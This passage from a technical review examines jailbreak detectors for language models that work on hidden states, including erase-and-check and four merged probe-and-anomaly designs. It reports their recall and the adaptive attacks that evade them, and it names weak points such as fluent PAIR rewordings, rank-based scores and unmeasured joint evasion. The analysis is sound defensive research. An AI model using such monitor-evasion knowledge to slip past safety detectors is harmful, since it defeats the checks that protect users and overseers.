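The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and a label that stays correct throughout the allowed range of changes. Images don't always meet these conditions. The 2024 scaling study estimated, from a small test with people, that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. Tramèr notes that his proof doesn't cover stickers placed on an object, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels covered, violates the triangle inequality.

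The difficulty is more basic with prompts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that there is no meaningful limit on what an attacker may write. An attacker can replace one prompt with a completely different one, and it still counts as an attack on the language model if it draws out the same dangerous instructions. In contrast, replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because "dog" is then the right answer.

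We could impose a limit anyway by counting the tokens that someone adds or removes. This count obeys the triangle inequality, so the first half of the theorem would apply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) takes a similar approach with erase-and-check, a method that removes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on what is left, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter catches a harmful request, erase-and-check is certain to catch the same request with extra text added, up to a chosen length. When the text is added at the end, there are few versions to check, so the search is quick, unlike the one in the theorem.

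The guarantee covered 92% of a set of harmful prompts with one filter and all of them with another. The first filter also let through 97% of harmless prompts when the method erased up to 20 tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover reworded or translated requests, or requests the filter would have missed without any added text.

Limiting an edit to a few tokens doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same either. "How do I get into my email account?" becomes a different kind of request if we replace "my" with "her", and a 20-token suffix can contain an entire harmful request. Conversely, a translation may change every word of a harmful request and leave it just as harmful.

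Hidden states do have a natural distance, but it doesn't help much. In the 1,000-dimension example, moving a typical harmful state by just over 1.67 gets it past both detectors, while two random benign states are about 45 apart. The pair's guarantee for that harmful state would cover movements of at most about 1.67, and an ordinary rewording could probably move the state much further.

The label also depends on the model. A photo of a dog shows a dog whichever classifier processes it, but the same prompt may get dangerous instructions from one model and a refusal from another. If we label only the prompt, an evasive prompt is a detector failure under the theorem even when the model refuses to answer. A pair of detectors could therefore fail by this standard and still stop every attack that works. Some working attacks did get past both detectors in the joint evasion experiments, but the theorem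 doesn't imply that such attacks must exist.

### What still applies to a pair of detectors

Part of the proof works for a safeguard that only allows or blocks prompts. Suppose it allows ordinary benign prompts and blocks every harmful one, even after changes of up to ε. A classifier can then handle a prompt that someone has changed by at most ε/2 by searching everything within ε/2 of it. It labels the prompt benign if the safeguard allows anything there, and harmful if the safeguard blocks everything.

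If the original was benign, the search reaches it and the safeguard allows it. If the original was harmful, every input in the search is within ε of it, so the safeguard blocks them all. The labels are therefore correct in both cases, whether the probe or the anomaly detector does the blocking. Anyone who claims that a probe and an anomaly detector together stop all evasion up to some size is also claiming to have a robust, if slow, way to tell which prompts started out harmful.

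However, ε has to be small, because no benign prompt that the safeguard allows can lie within ε of a harmful one, and the two email questions differ by a single word. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who rewrite the whole prompt, so it doesn't show whether any probe-detector pair works against them.

Tramèr's numerical check does not carry over to language models either, because there is no agreed classifier accuracy at half the distance to compare a detector with. For image detectors, he could use a long record of classifier results on the same images and the same sizes of change. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers usually have another language model judge it, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack.

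The history of image detectors is still a good reason to ask whether a tester knew about both detectors and tried to evade them together. Even that test is less conclusive for language models than it was for images. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches do, so a pair of detectors that withstands an automated search may fail against a patient human attacker.

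## Detectors that merge a learned direction with an anomaly score

Four designs published between December 2025 and June 2026 replace the probe and the anomaly detector with a single score. Each uses labelled examples to reduce the hidden states to a smaller set of numbers, then measures how far those numbers are from normal. The labels determine what the detector measures, as in a probe, and the threshold applies to that distance, as in an anomaly detector.

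### Fifteen similarities to the refusal direction

Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification after getting past the two alarms of JBShield. It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states line up with the refusal direction, the difference between the average harmful and average harmless states. On LLaMA3 8B it works like this:

1. Compute the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
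2. For a new prompt, take the hidden states of the last five tokens at each of those layers and compute the cosine similarity of each one to its layer's refusal direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The result is 15 numbers, called the prompt's fingerprint.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the harmless fingerprints, and separately those of the harmful ones, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
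4. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from the new fingerprint to each group, and keep the smaller of the two.
5. Flag the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold set so that 5% of ordinary prompts exceed it.

Step 4 lets plainly worded harmful requests pass because they lie close to the harmful group. This is deliberate, since the model already refuses most of them. The detector flags only prompts that match neither group.

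The first test used 164 jailbreaks written to evade JBShield. Their median distance was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both groups of ordinary prompts, and the AUROC was 0.99. The detector caught all 164 at a 5% false-positive rate and 133 (81%) at 1%. But the test included only 200 ordinary prompts, so a 1% rate means two false alarms. That sample is too small to measure recall at the 0.1% rate Anthropic's developers used for their classifiers.

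Layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of these jailbreaks, and adding the other two layers raised that to 100%. Using only the last token at all three layers caught 92.7%. If using all 15 numbers is worthwhile, it is mainly because an attacker has to match them all at once, which this comparison didn't test.

Derya and Sunar also tried nine standard kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each. The detector caught every prompt of five kinds, including encoded requests and requests translated into Zulu. It caught only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 97% and 77% for JBShield, which had learned from 30 examples of each kind of attack. The new detector had no such examples. Derya and Sunar attribute the PAIR result to its fluent rewordings, which produce hidden states close to those of harmless prompts.

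### Separating the request from its framing

Fluent rewordings are the main target of Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They divide a prompt into its goal, which is what the user wants, and its framing, which is how the user presents it. In their account, a model complies when

ω · (r − b) > U

where r lists the rewards of doing the task, b lists the penalties, U is a threshold, and ω is the weight that the framing puts on each consideration. Suppose r − b is +2 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, and U is 0. With equal weights of 1 the total is −1, so the model refuses. A framing that halves the weight on safety makes the total 0.5, so the model complies, although the task is the same. This is a way of thinking about jailbreaks, not a measurement of what the model computes.

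To find the framing in a hidden state, Farzam and colleagues built a collection of prompt pairs. Some pairs share a goal but differ in framing, and others share a framing but differ in goal. A small network learns from these pairs to turn each hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing, while the language model itself stays unchanged. Training minimizes

contrastive loss + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × rebuilding error

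The contrastive loss is low when prompts with the same goal have similar goal vectors and prompts with different goals have dissimilar ones, and when the same is true of framings and framing vectors. The overlap is the average squared dot product of the goal and framing vectors. The rebuilding error measures how far the original hidden state is from the one reproduced from both vectors, and minimizing it keeps the network from discarding information.

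Not every framing suits every goal, so the two are bound to be somewhat related in coherent text. Farzam and colleagues therefore don't try to force the overlap between the goal and framing vectors to zero. They prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, each vector would contain all the information about its factor. With real data, the separation is only approximate.

The detector, FrameShield, measures how anomalous the framing vector is. Unusual subjects should cause fewer false alarms, because most of the information about the subject is in the other vector. However, a harmful request in an ordinary framing should get a low anomaly score, so the system would depend on the model to refuse it. A novelist who sets up a scene in an odd but innocent way might also trigger an alarm. Farzam and colleagues report better detection across several model families, with little extra computation.

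### Ranking a prompt's neighbours

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compares each prompt with a reference set of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

1. Record the hidden state of every reference prompt's last token at every layer.
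2. For a new prompt, sort the 1,600 reference prompts at each layer from nearest to farthest.
3. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their positions in the sorted list.
4. Put the averages in order, one for each layer.
5. Score the sequence with an isolation forest fitted only to the sequences of benign prompts. An isolation forest splits the data at random, again and again, and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

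If a prompt's ten nearest neighbours at some layer are all benign, they hold positions 1 to 10, and their average position is 5.5. If 20 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, the average is at least 25.5. A benign prompt should have low averages at every layer. A jailbreak tends to have high averages at some layers and low ones at others, as it moves between the malicious and benign prompts.

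The isolation forest learns only from benign sequences, but the detector still needs the labelled malicious prompts, because without them every prompt would score 5.5 at every layer. The detector also ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a prompt unlike anything in either group can still have a low average if the benign prompts are slightly closer than the malicious ones.

The average AUROC over ten kinds of attack ranged from 0.923 on Vicuna 7B to 0.953 on Mistral 7B. On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of the jailbreaks from one automated attack at a 5% false-positive rate. It flagged only 2% of "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which are innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake. The 2% may be an underestimate, since 200 of the 800 benign reference prompts came from the same benchmark as those test questions. When the reference prompts came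 from one benign and one malicious dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.880.

Recall falls quickly at stricter thresholds. In a separate measurement on the same kind of attack, the detector caught 93% at a 5% false-positive rate, 74% at 1%, and 19% at 0.1%. The two other detectors in that comparison caught 12% and 3% at the 0.1% rate.

### Comparing two distances

The contrastive score in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* is for models that take images as well as text. It works in three steps:

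1. Choose a layer using pairs of prompts that are almost identical in wording, one benign and one malicious. The best layer is the one that separates the two kinds most cleanly, as judged by the width of the gap between them, the compactness of each cluster, and the distance between the averages relative to the spread. In LLaVA 1.6 7B this gives layers near the middle, with the best results at layer 16.
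2. Train a small network to reduce the last token's 4,096 numbers to 256. Its loss function rewards keeping inputs from the same dataset together, keeping different datasets apart, and moving the benign and malicious averages away from each other.
3. In the reduced space, take the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign Gaussian and subtract the distance to the nearest malicious one. High scores indicate harm.

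This approximates the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under the malicious distribution with how probable it is under the benign one. For one Gaussian of each kind, the exact log ratio is

½ (D_b² − D_m²) + ½ log(|Σ_b| / |Σ_m|)

where D_b and D_m are the distances to the benign and malicious groups, and the determinant |Σ| measures the overall size of a group's spread. The detector uses plain distances instead of squared ones and drops the second term. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score has higher recall than the exact ratio at the same false-positive rate. The guarantee covers only harm that follows the same distribution as the malicious training data.

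Comparing two distances helps a detector avoid flagging benign inputs just because they are unfamiliar. JailDAM is an autoencoder detector trained only on benign data. When the paper added new kinds of benign data to the test, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell from 95% to 57%. On a harder benchmark, adding a second autoencoder trained on malicious data and comparing the two reconstruction errors raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. The contrastive Mahalanobis score reached 0.986 on LLaVA.

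The same comparison can let unfamiliar harmful prompts through. Suppose an unusual but innocent prompt is at distance 30 from the nearest benign group and 32 from the nearest malicious one. An anomaly detector with a threshold of 20 would flag it. Its contrastive score is 30 − 32 = −2, so it passes when the threshold for that score is 0. A new kind of harmful prompt at the same two distances also scores −2 and passes.

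Something similar happened in the paper's tests on conversations that seem harmless at first and become malicious over several turns. The detector failed to catch them without training examples, but it improved dramatically with just five to ten. Someone has to discover the attack before even those few examples can be collected.

The paper's threshold also produces too many false positives for daily use. Recall was about 97% on LLaVA with a false positive rate of 15%, and about 98% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with a rate of 24%. The paper suggests that, because AUROC is high, recall would stay high with a false positive rate below 1%. AUROC can't establish that, as the low recall of plain Mahalanobis distance on LLaMA3 8B showed.

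### Why merging might succeed

None of these designs catches everything that the separate probe and anomaly detector were meant to catch together. Representation Trajectory Verification and FrameShield leave plain harmful requests to the model's own refusals. The other two measure closeness to known harm, so they may miss inputs that are far from all known examples. The reason to merge is that the combined detector might be harder to evade, not that it covers more kinds of input.

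One reason is the smaller number of dimensions. In Derya and Sunar's first test, the median squared distance was about 50 for jailbreaks and about 7 for ordinary prompts. The difference of 43 corresponds to a shift of about 6.6 standard deviations. Under the Gaussian assumptions of the earlier 1,000-dimension example, a 15-dimension detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 99% of inputs shifted that far. A 1,000-dimension detector with the same false-positive rate would catch about 9%, assuming the other 985 dimensions carried no sign of the attack. The measured recall was lower, at 81%, presumably because real fingerprints aren't exactly Gaussian.

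The hidden states from three layers and five tokens, with 4,096 entries each, contain 61,440 numbers, but the detector keeps only 15 combinations of them. Any change to the hidden states that preserves these 15 similarities also preserves the score. The acceptance region is therefore bounded in the space of fingerprints, but in the full space it is unbounded in nearly every direction, like a probe's half-space. Derya and Sunar accept that the size of the fingerprint doesn't by itself make the detector harder to fool, since Bailey and colleagues got past detectors that used thousands of dimensions.

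Derya and Sunar rely more on a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker has to suppress refusal to get a harmful answer, but also keep the activation pattern of an ordinary prompt to pass the detector. They argue that an input can rarely do both, because harmless prompts are positively aligned with the refusal direction at layer 18, while suppressing refusal requires moving away from that direction.

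This explanation has a problem. By the paper's definition, the refusal direction points from the harmless average towards the harmful one, so harmful prompts should on average lie further along it, but the paper's charts show the opposite. If the definition is right, suppressing refusal moves a harmful prompt towards the harmless pattern, and the two aims agree. Since the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts, it would probably also comply with a harmful prompt whose fingerprint matched theirs perfectly.

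In Derya and Sunar's adaptive tests, every input that evaded the detector also got past the model's refusal. This is consistent with the idea that looking harmless doesn't make it harder to suppress refusal. If it did, we might expect the model to refuse some of the inputs that evaded the detector.

A weaker version of the conflict is more plausible. The model computes its later layers from its earlier ones, so an attacker can't adjust each layer separately. The jailbreaks aimed at JBShield had fingerprints between the two ordinary groups at layer 18, but by layer 32 the fingerprints had moved back towards the harmful group. The prompt must also still contain the harmful request in some form, or the answer won't be harmful. Processing that request may leave signs at some layer or token even when refusal is gone. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics depends on the same idea, that a jailbreak will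 look malicious at some point as it passes through the model.

It is still unknown whether an attacker can avoid producing these signs. A merged detector checks for them in more places than a probe at one layer, and with less irrelevant variation than a Mahalanobis detector on raw hidden states. This makes evasion harder, but some inputs might still pass every check.

### Results against attackers who knew the design

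The table compares the three designs on the designers' own tests. The rows for recall use attacks that weren't aimed at the detector.

| | Representation Trajectory Verification | Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Contrastive Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5% false positives | 100% | 93–95% | 97% at 15% false positives |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 81% | 74% | not reported |
| Adaptive result | 7% of attacks succeeded | 76% recall on Llama 2, 85% on Vicuna | no adaptive test in the main experiments |

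#### Seven successes in a hundred

Derya and Sunar gave the attacker full knowledge of their detector. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with 53.4% against JBShield, and took 13 times as much computation per request. About 95% of attempts got past the model's refusals, and the detector stopped most of those.

With about 100 requests per attack, 7% is seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. The factor of 13 is an average that includes all the failures, most of which used nearly the whole budget. Successful attempts took less than five times the JBShield average. Derya and Sunar suggest that these requests naturally produce hidden states close to harmless ones. If so, the detector gives little protection against them, regardless of the average.

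The attack also had a limited computation budget, so an evasive input may still exist when the search runs out of budget without finding one. The paper's formula for the attack doesn't match its description in words, so it is somewhat unclear how demanding the test was.

An attacker may not need that kind of search. The detector missed 42% of PAIR prompts, which nobody had designed to evade it. Not all of the missed prompts would have drawn a harmful answer, but the 7% is clearly not an upper limit for every method of attack. Derya and Sunar also leave open whether their detector would withstand attacks like those of Bailey and colleagues, which assumed the attacker had more access to the model than a user typing prompts.

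#### A joint rate that nobody measured

Under adaptive attack, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics had a reported recall of 85% on Vicuna 7B and 76% on Llama 2 7B. Four other detectors had recall between 0% and 28% when attacks targeted them.

The Manifold Trajectory Kinetics paper also estimates joint evasion, the share of attacks that both draw a harmful answer and pass the detector. It multiplies the share that draw a harmful answer by the share that the detector misses. The result is about 17% on Llama 2 (0.72 × 0.24) and about 13% on Vicuna (0.88 × 0.15). The other four detectors averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna.

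Multiplying the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer by the share the detector misses gives the correct joint rate only if the detector catches working attacks as often as failed ones. That may not hold, because the filter Luo and colleagues tested blocked failed jailbreaks far more often than successful ones. If the two shares come from the same attacks, the joint rate could be as high as 24% on Llama 2 and 15% on Vicuna. In another of the adaptive tests on Llama 2, 38% of attacks drew a harmful answer and the detector caught 52%. Multiplying 38% by the 48% it missed gives 18%, but the true figure could be anywhere up to 38%.

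The detector's reliance on ranks may also make it look more robust than it is. A rank stays the same while the hidden state moves a little, then jumps when one neighbour overtakes another. Automated attacks usually improve an input by following small changes in a score, so they can't target ranks directly and have to use a substitute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes many image defences whose developers mistook this kind of obstacle for robustness. The detector's designers acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep hidden states among benign ones throughout the network and still draw a harmful answer.

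#### Small models and designers' own tests

These adaptive tests used language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Derya and Sunar used only one, LLaMA3 8B. Their choice of layers is specific to that model, so anyone using the method on another model would have to choose the layers again. The results don't show whether signs of a jailbreak would be clearer or fainter in a larger model.

Each detector's designers also ran its tests. They had good reason to try hard, but so did the developers of the image defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke. Those developers had run adaptive tests too. The contrastive Mahalanobis score has the highest AUROC of any detector in its own comparison, but the main experiments don't test it against an attacker who knows how it works.
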